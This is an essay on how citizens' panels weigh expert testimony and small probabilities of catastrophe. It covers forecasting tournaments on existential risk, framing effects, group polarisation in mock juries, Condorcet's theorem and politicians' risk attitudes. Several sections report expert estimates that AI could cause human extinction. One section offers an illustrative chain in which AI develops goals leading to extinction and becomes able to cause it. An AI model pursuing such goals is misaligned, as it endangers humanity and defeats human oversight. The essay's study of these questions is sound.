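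Members also need to practice weighing evidence before they hear any. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel studies a ballot measure and writes a guide for other voters, starts with an exercise in weighing competing arguments. The Scottish juries had no such session, and the researchers who ran them later recommended one.

### Do experts steer the result?

An online mini-public in Finland in March 2021 tested whether the order in which members hear experts affects their views. Its 70 members discussed COVID-19 restrictions. Half heard two health experts on the first day and a lawyer and a sociologist on the second, and the other half heard them in the opposite order. The health experts worried more about infection, while the other two put more weight on basic rights and social harm. After one day, members who had started with the health experts were more in favour of binding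 rules instead of recommendations. The second day's speakers reversed the shift, and by the end the order had made no clear difference.

With 35 people in each half, the organisers could have missed a small lasting effect. Still, the result suggests that one kind of expert can shift members' views and another kind can shift them back. If every witness at a hearing on reactors were a nuclear engineer, there would be no other kind of expert to shift them back.

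Members may also question some kinds of evidence less than others. Drury (2021), in *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*, found that the Scottish jurors more readily combined economic evidence with their knowledge of the area, while they tended to treat arguments about health and the environment as reasons in themselves. If other panels behave similarly, they will question the evidence on safety less than the evidence on jobs.

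In *A Democracy Paradox in Studies of Science and Technology* (2011), Eva Lövbrand, Roger Pielke and Silke Beck raised a more basic objection. Many scholars of science and technology hold that decisions about technology gain legitimacy when experts and the public deliberate together. But no public deliberation has endorsed that claim, so these scholars rest it on their own authority and exempt their own expertise from the test they apply to everyone else's. Pielke later warned that experts who lead a deliberation may simply lead the public, which would be technocracy, or rule by experts, described in democratic language. Craig, in *Citizen Forums Against Technocracy?*, expects little from such forums above the local level and thinks they may make technocracy worse.

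The objection applies to much of the Scottish process, in which organisers and their board chose the subject, the handbook and the witnesses. Defenders reply that the alternative also relies on experts. Holst and Molander treat expertise as unavoidable and ask how a democracy can defensibly accommodate it. Roberts and colleagues draw on the political theorists Mark Brown and Alfred Moore, who want experts to face active public scrutiny. An adviser who briefs a minister in private has to convince only the minister, whereas a witness before a jury must persuade lay people who have also heard an opponent. Pielke himself thinks assemblies are worth holding if organisers run them well. These replies justify a jury only if its members can hear real opponents and have some say over who appears.

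The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out the means and consequences. Critics answer that citizens care about means too. The division also fails when one expert's estimate of a danger is a hundred times another's, because somebody then has to decide whom to believe, and that choice may settle the whole question.

### When experts disagree a hundredfold

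Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and several serious accidents to study. Nobody has comparable records for human extinction.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Within a single group, individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of up to about 100 billion.

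*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, although the institute offered money for persuasive arguments. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments and often left them waiting for replies.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 added video calls and dealt only with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 specialists concerned about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

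| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The higher estimate was 250 times the lower one at the start and about 170 times at the end. The gap narrowed partly because of outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

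Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not fully explain their disagreement. Nor was it mainly about the next few years, since the answer to one of the best test questions they found, whether evaluators would see certain autonomous abilities in AI by 2030, would on average close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%. Since they could not settle the question in eight weeks, a panel that meets for four days is unlikely to do so.

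Different definitions can make the disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In that study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. A member who saw the 10% figure beside the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction could easily think both groups had answered the same question.

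Lay people's estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of format in a briefing book could therefore greatly shift members' estimates, even if the facts stayed the same.

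### How lay people can judge between experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, including how well each answers the other; whether other experts agree; the two experts' credentials and how their peers rate them; their interests or biases; and how often they have been right before. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that ordinary citizens can apply similar tests using little more than the internet. They would check whether experts have relevant training, are honest and are willing to answer criticism, and then whether the qualified experts agree. Her main example was climate change, on which qualified experts overwhelmingly agree.

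Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best guide to whom to trust. Anyone can check whether an eclipse arrived when an astronomer predicted, without understanding the calculation. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction like this, so the next best test is whether people who predict nearer events well agree about distant ones. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Specialists and superforecasters scored about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists had given it 8.6%. A juror could reasonably give the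 specialists some credit for this, but forecasting AI's abilities is very different from forecasting extinction.

Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring about as well as the tournament's 3rd-percentile participant. This is a good reason to ask a panel what risk it would accept and to avoid treating its probability estimate as a finding.

Counting how many experts hold each view doesn't help much, because the result depends on who counts as an expert. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Goldman pointed out that extra experts add little if they repeat one another's view, and people in a small community may well have learned theirs from the same sources. Credentials don't show whom to trust either. An AI researcher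 understands the systems but may know little about how governments would respond to a dangerous one, while superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers are known within about two years.

Experts on both sides often have a stake in the estimate of risk. An engineer at an AI company gains from a low estimate, and a researcher with a grant to study AI risk gains from a high one. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the adversarial collaboration, also referred some of the concerned participants. Members may therefore discount both sides, but they cannot know by how much. As for the quality of the arguments, both groups in the collaboration were well informed and could state the opposing case.

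Anderson's tests of honesty remain useful. Members can see without technical training when a witness misquotes an opponent's estimate or repeats a claim after someone has refuted it, and they can give that witness less weight. They will still have to choose between honest experts who disagree.

### The Harvard survey of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the arguments with him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees could answer the same survey, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if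 companies carried on largely unimpeded.

In Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median risk estimate among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range's midpoint to another's. 54 people did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with an average rise of 12 points; nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

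Most jurors would be newcomers, and the survey suggests that an hour with one persuasive speaker might influence them considerably, but it doesn't show how a jury would judge AI. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median answer before it began was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They heard objections from a moderator but had no opposing witness to question, and a persuasive sceptic might have moved them in the other direction. They did not deliberate in small groups, so the survey did not test group polarisation, and they had no decision to make. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected.

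### A balanced briefing on one disputed probability

Suppose a government asks a panel of 40 whether it should leave the development of more capable AI to companies, license it or halt it for now. The witnesses disagree about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side says 0.12% and the other 20%, as in the adversarial collaboration. The organisers could proceed as follows:

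1. They appoint an oversight group with equal numbers from each side and some people from neither. It agrees the remit, defines the catastrophe and states what the estimates assume about regulation.
2. Each side writes its case to the same length, along with a summary of the other side's case that the other side must accept. The briefing book gives the estimates as percentages and as 12 and 2,000 chances in 10,000, and explains how the organisers found the witnesses.
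3. Members privately record their first view of the three options. A lottery then splits them into two halves, which hear the two sides in opposite orders. Each side has two witnesses and the same speaking time.
4. All four witnesses answer questions together. Members then call others from an open list, in person or by live video.
5. Members record their views again after the hearings and after their final discussion. A control group answers the same questions. If the two halves still differ after the hearings, the organisers publish the difference, although with 20 people in each they would detect only a large one.

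The witnesses can make the disagreement easier to examine by dividing it into steps. The steps below follow the main disagreements the Forecasting Research Institute found, but the probabilities are invented to match the two totals. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses humans in time | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
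| It develops goals that could lead to extinction | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Society fails to respond adequately | 40% | 70% | 1.75 |
| The AI is able to cause the catastrophe | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| All four | 0.12% | 19.6% | 163 |

The second and fourth steps together account for a factor of 35, which is most of the gap, so members should ask most of their questions about those steps. The concerned witnesses might object that the chain leaves out other ways a disaster could happen, and that adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Both sides should therefore approve the steps before anyone fills in the numbers.

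Facilitators should not combine the two estimates for the members. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. A member who would support a halt at any risk above 2% would support it based on the average but oppose it based on the geometric mean.

Facilitators can ask each member how high the risk would have to be before they supported a licence or a halt. Suppose one member says 0.1% for a licence and 2% for a halt. Both sides' experts estimate the risk at above 0.1%, so this member can recommend licensing without deciding who is right. Experts sometimes agree in this way too. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Whether the member supports a halt still depends on which witnesses they believe, and the panel's report should record how many members were in that position.

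## How group discussion changes judgements of unlikely disasters

After the briefing, panel members must base a recommendation on a small, disputed probability of enormous harm. Psychologists have found that individuals do this inconsistently. Discussion usually shifts their judgements, but not always towards caution.

### Small probabilities and large numbers

People who want to avoid a risk should consider both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Researchers often test whether they do by asking what they would pay to remove the risk. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) collects studies in which the answers hardly depend on the probability. In one, people offered about the same insurance premium on average whether the chance of a loss was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and few people have an intuitive sense of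 how small a 1 in a million chance is. But people who compare several probabilities side by side also adjust too little. Participants in another study would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

Strong feelings seem to make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a $20 penalty or, in another version, of a painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid the penalty, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Sunstein ran a similar test with 83 law students, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer rose by 173% if the question just mentioned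 cancer, and by 81% if it described a gruesome death. With only about 20 students in each group, the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

Probability neglect can make people ignore a danger as well as overreact to it. In insurance experiments, people treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero, but pay far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above it. When researchers gave the chance of dying in a car accident as 0.00000025 per trip, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt. At that rate, someone who makes 50,000 trips in a lifetime would face about a 1 in 80 chance of dying. People may therefore respond more calmly to a briefing book that gives a reactor's accident risk per year than to one that gives the risk over 60 years of operation.

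People also respond weakly to the size of a harm, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood projects. On average, they gave about £13,000 to save one person in Britain, £15,000 to save five and £23,000 to save 32. Few reached the spending limit for these numbers of lives, so the limit does not explain the pattern. Some may have reasoned that a flood barrier costs the same however many people live behind it. *Beyond ordinal scales* describes a better-known study in which people would pay much the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. Researchers still dispute how common such insensitivity is.

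A panel member who judges this way will be only slightly more alarmed by a disaster that kills a billion people than by one that kills a million.

### Extinction compared with lesser disasters

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates two reasons for fearing extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted it for a survey with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst: 83% of a British sample, 88% of an American one and 66% of a group of Oxford students. The researchers then asked whether the difference is greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead.

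Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction also removes every later generation. Most lay people chose the first. That is the right choice for anyone who counts only deaths among the living, because the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. The answer depends on how much weight a person gives to future generations and to everything else that would end with humanity.

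Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who chose the second difference, among those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
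| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and overlook the long term unless something reminds them of it. A short text saying that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a terrible catastrophe, doubled the share in both countries. An oversight group should therefore check such a paragraph in a briefing book as carefully as it checks a disputed probability. It should also scrutinise the witnesses, because people who worked on reducing existential risk consistently chose the second difference and so may differ from panel members in their values as well as their estimates.

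The American and student samples replicated the British result, but no other team is known to have repeated the test. The closest follow-up is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which covers how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they think it deserves. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. Asked how high the chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become society's top priority, Americans gave a median of 30% and Chinese respondents 40%. About seven in ten Americans gave a threshold higher than their own estimate, so by their own standards extinction was not yet likely enough to be the top priority.

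Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. When these participants then answered the same question about extinction, their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who had not considered the city. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority against health care, education and other public concerns. In a second experiment, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. The training did not change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

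These results weaken the case for asking panel members what level of risk would justify a licence or a halt. Members can name a threshold, but it may have little to do with what they later recommend. However, the participants worked alone at a computer for a quarter of an hour, which is a weak test because panel members can point out each other's inconsistencies and ask for an explanation.

### From the risky shift to group polarisation

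James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, provided the first well-known evidence against the idea, which many people held in the 1950s, that committees were timid. Stoner gave management students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dilemmas such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which he would recommend the risk. Groups of students then discussed the same dilemmas and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept a lower chance of success than their members had on average, and psychologists named this the risky shift.

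Stoner's students were all men training to be managers, who may not have wanted to look timid in front of one another. But other psychologists soon found the same shift among ordinary undergraduates of both sexes. Zajonc and colleagues list two of the explanations that followed, namely that people grow bolder when they see a problem for the second time and that members who like risk are more persuasive.

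Neither explains why some dilemmas consistently moved groups the other way. One concerned an engaged couple who had begun to doubt they would be happy together. In *Risky and cautious shifts in group decisions* (1968), Stoner linked the direction of the shift to widely held values. People admire boldness in a career and prudence in a marriage, and discussion moved groups further towards whichever they already favoured.

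In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect did not require risk. Discussion made French students' favourable view of President de Gaulle more favourable, and their unfavourable view of Americans more unfavourable. Psychologists now call this group polarisation, which *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes as a striking regularity. The term means that a single group moves together towards the extreme it was already nearer, whereas in everyday use polarisation means that two camps move apart.

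One explanation is that jurors hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour. Suppose 8 of 12 jurors lean towards refusing a reactor, and each juror knows two arguments for their own side that nobody else has thought of. The discussion can then bring out 16 arguments for refusal and only 8 for approval. Even a juror who weighs every argument equally will probably end up more opposed. Another explanation is that people want others to think well of them, so they shift once they see where the group stands. This kind of shift doesn't give them better reasons for their view, as hearing new arguments can.

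### What happened when mock juries discussed damages

The best-known jury experiment on this subject concerns punitive damages, which American juries award on top of compensation to punish a wrongdoer. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, recruited about 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each person judged a case privately, then joined a group of six that had to reach a unanimous verdict. The verdict was either a sum of money or a rating from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment).

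Discussion polarised the ratings. A jury's rating was usually higher than its median juror's starting rating if that was 4 or above, and lower if it was below 4. Jurors who were already angry about a badly built yacht on which a man had nearly drowned became angrier, while discussion made them more lenient about a shopper's fall on an escalator that stopped suddenly, which they saw as more of an accident.

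With sums of money, by contrast, discussion raised even the low awards. In the yacht case, the median award was $450,000 among individuals and $1 million among juries. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. In one jury, three members had privately proposed $10 million and the others $2 million, $300,000 and $200,000, but the jury awarded $15 million. The researchers attribute the general rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

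Discussion also made awards less predictable. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, explains that people largely agree on how outrageous an act is but not on how to translate that into dollars, because the dollar scale has no upper limit or reference points. Two panels could similarly agree that a technology is very dangerous but recommend safety budgets that differ by a factor of ten. Organisers could reduce this problem by giving panels comparisons, such as what the country spends on flood defences.

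The experiment is a limited guide to panels on technology. Its jurors judged harm that had already happened and that someone could be blamed for. An unbuilt reactor provokes less outrage, although a company that hid its test results might provoke a lot. The jurors also worked in small groups and, unlike members of a citizens' jury, did not question rival experts. They had to be unanimous, which gives dissenters a reason to give way to the majority.

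### When discussion does not polarise

The main evidence that discussion does not always polarise groups comes from deliberative polls. Sunstein (2000) accepts that the groups in James Fishkin's polls do not polarise, "at least not systematically", and attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive material with competing claims.

More recently, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 on taxes and benefits, voting rules, energy, and AI chatbots. Across 65 proposals, the changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of participants' opinions fell by 0.13 points on average, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31. The study also had 4,088 people talk with a chatbot instead of one another, either about the proposals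 or, in a control group, about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, the gap between the parties did not narrow, so talking with a source of information was apparently not enough to bring them together. Opinions in this group became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the control group.

These figures show that the two camps moved closer together, but that does not rule out group polarisation. Suppose half of a panel rates its concern about a technology at 6 out of 10 and the other half at 8. If everyone ends at 8, the gap has closed, but the average has risen from 7 to 8, further from the midpoint of the scale. Something similar happened in the 2021 poll on climate and energy. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, and nearly all the changes of opinion favoured doing more about climate change. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues,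 therefore separates "homogenisation", a narrowing in the spread of opinion, from "polarisation", a shift in the average towards the nearer extreme.

If the evidence on a danger is strong, a panel that began mildly worried ought to end very worried, so a move towards an extreme does not prove that the discussion went wrong. To tell whether good reasons or social pressure caused the move, researchers need to vary how the discussion works while keeping the subject the same.

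In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put 63 people in Colorado into like-minded groups, with liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. After they discussed global warming and other disputed issues, each side became more extreme. In Finland, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) also used like-minded groups, to discuss the status of the Swedish language. The groups that talked freely polarised. Other groups had a facilitator and rules about respecting one another and giving reasons, which largely prevented polarisation. An earlier Finnish experiment, on immigration, also found that like-minded groups with facilitators did not become more extreme.

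Deliberative polls have other features that probably help. Organisers assign people to small groups at random, so few groups are wholly one-sided. The briefing papers and rival experts supply arguments that nobody in a group would have thought of. Because the final questionnaire is private, participants can disagree with their group without anyone knowing. Organisers normally introduce these features together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

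Differences of opinion within the group may matter less than they seem to, since juries in the damages experiment shifted as much when their members began far apart as when they nearly agreed. The deliberative polls had facilitation, outside arguments and a private final answer, all of which the mock juries lacked. Most citizens' juries have facilitation and outside arguments, but they usually finish with a joint report and often with an open vote. Organisers could easily add a secret ballot and publish its result beside the report.

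### Whether many heads are wiser

Supporters of assemblies sometimes appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If each member is more likely than not to choose correctly, and members judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

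Take a panel of 101 that must decide whether the chance of a serious accident is above or below the legal limit. Each member has a 0.6 probability of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 members are, and the probability of this is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 101. The sum is about 0.98, so a crowd of people who are each only slightly better than a coin toss becomes very reliable.

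But the members of a panel all read the same briefing book. Suppose it misleads them in one case in five, and each member's probability of being right then falls to 0.4. In those cases the theorem implies that a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, and the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.79.

| Members | Majority right, briefing always sound | Majority right, briefing misleads one time in five |
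|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Most of the loss occurs because everyone is misled at once. If 101 members had the same average accuracy, each with a 0.56 probability of being right, but made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 89% of the time. With a shared briefing, adding members cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

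Adding a second briefing team would improve accuracy more than adding another hundred members. Suppose the organisers split 99 people into three panels of 33, give each panel a briefing book from a different team, and adopt the verdict that at least two panels reach. If the teams make their mistakes independently, the final answer is right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than with the single panel of 101. In practice the teams would rely on many of the same experts, so the gain would be smaller.

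Discussion also makes members less independent, though it may still be worthwhile because they can correct one another's errors and share what they know. If discussion raised each member's accuracy from 60% to 70% but led everyone to adopt the same view, the panel would be right only 70% of the time. With a sound briefing and no discussion, the panel's vote would be right 98% of the time. A private vote before the discussion lets the organisers check whether the group has abandoned a better answer.

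Condorcet's theorem does not distinguish between wrongly refusing a technology and wrongly approving one. But approving a dangerous reactor may lead to the catastrophic loss of a city, which is far worse than going without the electricity from a safe one. Requiring a two-thirds majority to approve would make wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common, but the theorem does not determine how large the majority should be. It also does not apply to how much risk is acceptable, since that is a value judgment.

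### Speaking for people not yet born

Future generations have the most at stake in a decision about extinction, but they cannot attend the discussion. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed a method called Future Design to represent them. Some members of a group take the role of people from a later generation and argue for that generation's interests.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory game, described in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three chose between two sums of money, the larger of which left less for the next group. The smaller, sustainable sum was the choice of 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later generations. Part of this increase probably came directly from the instructions, which gave that member a reason to favour the sustainable choice, but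 he or she still had to persuade at least one of the others.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used the method in 2015 to plan for the year 2060. Some groups of residents planned as themselves, and others imagined that they were living in 2060. The two kinds of group then negotiated a joint plan, and more than half of its measures came from the groups that had spoken for the future. These groups gave up nothing by speaking for the future, and the plan did not concern a catastrophe.

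The role-play may also be unnecessary if ordinary deliberation already brings future people to mind. Katariina Kulha and colleagues examined this in *For the Sake of the Future* (2021), using a mini-public on the future of Finland's Satakunta region in which only some participants took on the role of future people. This kind of comparison can separate the effect of the role from that of the discussion, which the Yahaba exercise could not do. The reminder that Schubert and colleagues gave their participants is a simpler alternative, since a few sentences about the long term changed many answers without role-play or discussion.

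Greater concern for future people can support opposite recommendations. A panel member who represents people living in 2100 might oppose a reactor because of its waste or support it because it would help limit climate change. On advanced AI, the same member could demand a halt to avoid extinction, or faster development because a cure for some disease would benefit every generation after its discovery.

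### Which way a panel will move

The theories predict that discussion will change a panel's judgement, but not that it will make the panel more cautious. Group polarisation strengthens the members' initial leaning, which can depend on what the panel is asked to decide. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When they asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. If discussion strengthened both leanings, a panel asked the first question would become more determined to prevent extinction, while a panel dividing a budget among the eight issues might give extinction even less money than its members first intended. Neither sample discussed the issues, so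 this prediction remains untested.

Discussion would favour caution if arguments for safety persuaded people more than arguments for accepting a risk, as arguments for higher damages did in the mock juries. This is plausible, because few people want to tell a room that a thousand deaths are acceptable. But Stoner's management students moved towards risk, so discussion can favour boldness in a group that admires it. This may also happen on a panel that hears about a technology mainly as a chance to cure diseases or outcompete a rival country.

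Officials also decide in groups, and a cabinet of close allies has less protection against polarisation than a well-run jury with rival witnesses and a facilitator. If politicians are individually more willing than the public to take risks, as some surveys suggest, discussion among themselves could make them bolder still. A jury that began wary of a technology could become warier, leaving the two groups further apart than they started, but only if the officials leaned in favour of that technology before their own discussion.

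## Whether elected officials take more risks than the public

In several countries, researchers have asked politicians and other people the same questions about risk. The politicians are usually somewhat more willing to take risks, though not on every test. Most of the questions are very different from a decision about a catastrophe.

### How German politicians rate themselves

In December 2011, researchers posted a questionnaire to all 620 members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, asking how willing they were to take risks on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very). Of these, 175 replied. About 20,000 people in Germany get the same question every year in a household survey. *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017) compares the politicians with voters, and also includes 106 senior ministry officials who answered the question in 2014.

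| Group | Year | Average willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2011 | 4.5 |
| Men with higher education | 2011 | 5.2 |
| Members of the Bundestag | 2011 | 6.4 |
| Voters | 2014 | 4.6 |
| Men with higher education | 2014 | 5.1 |
| Ministry officials | 2014 | 5.7 |

Part of the gap in risk tolerance between politicians and voters comes from the makeup of parliament. Men and people with more education say they are more willing to take risks, and the Bundestag has a larger share of both than the electorate. But its members also scored 1.2 points higher on willingness to take risks than educated men, and higher even than self-employed people, according to *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013).

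Elections probably don't fully explain the difference, because ministry officials never face election and still rated their willingness to take risks about a point higher than voters rated theirs. Bolder people may be more likely to seek powerful jobs. Choosing jurors by lottery largely avoids this, since they do not need to want a political career.

The scale doesn't specify what is at risk or for whom. Someone who left a secure job to run for parliament might answer 7 and still vote against a reactor. A parliament's decisions also depend on more than its members' temperaments, and Thomas and colleagues point out that checks and balances can restrain politicians who are inclined to take risks.

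### The "Asian disease" task

Experiments ask people to choose between options instead of rating themselves. The best-known task comes from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In it, a country expects an unusual disease (an "Asian disease" in the original) to kill 600 people and has to pick one of two programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

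Other participants see the same programmes described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both programmes result in 400 deaths on average under either wording. Yet in the original experiment, 28% chose the gamble when the wording mentioned lives saved, and 78% when it mentioned deaths.

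Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the task to 154 members of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli parliaments and to 1,557 citizens of those countries. The Belgian politicians and citizens all came from Dutch-speaking Flanders. The appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the share who chose the gamble.

| Wording | Politicians | Citizens |
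|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Both, as estimated by a statistical model | 63% | 54% |

The model weights the two wordings equally but averages them on a different scale. The simple averages are 60.5% and 53.5%, a gap of 7 points instead of 9. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published margins of error. Politicians gambled more than citizens in all three countries, but the national samples were small, with only 29 politicians in Israel. The Canadian sample also underrepresented the governing Conservatives, who held 54% of the seats but made up 33% of the participants.

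The wording affected choices far more than whether the person choosing was a politician. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved raised the share who gambled by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens. An oversight group that checks a briefing book's wording may therefore affect the outcome more than the decision to use a jury.

### Gambling to avoid a loss is not accepting a catastrophe

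Choosing the gamble in the disease task is weak evidence that a politician tolerates disaster. The disease is coming either way, and only the gamble could save everyone. Its worst outcome is 600 deaths, only one and a half times the 400 that are certain under the other option. A government that licenses a dangerous technology, by contrast, accepts a small chance of enormous harm that it could have avoided by refusing.

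A better test would offer a different pair of programmes. Under the first, 10 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that 10,000 people die, and otherwise nobody does. Both lead to 10 deaths on average, but here only the gamble risks a catastrophe.

Many people who gambled in the disease task would probably play safe when a loss is unlikely. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. They therefore gamble to escape a likely loss but pay to avoid an unlikely one, as they do when they buy insurance. Because the disease task involves likely losses, it cannot show whether politicians are bolder than citizens about unlikely ones.

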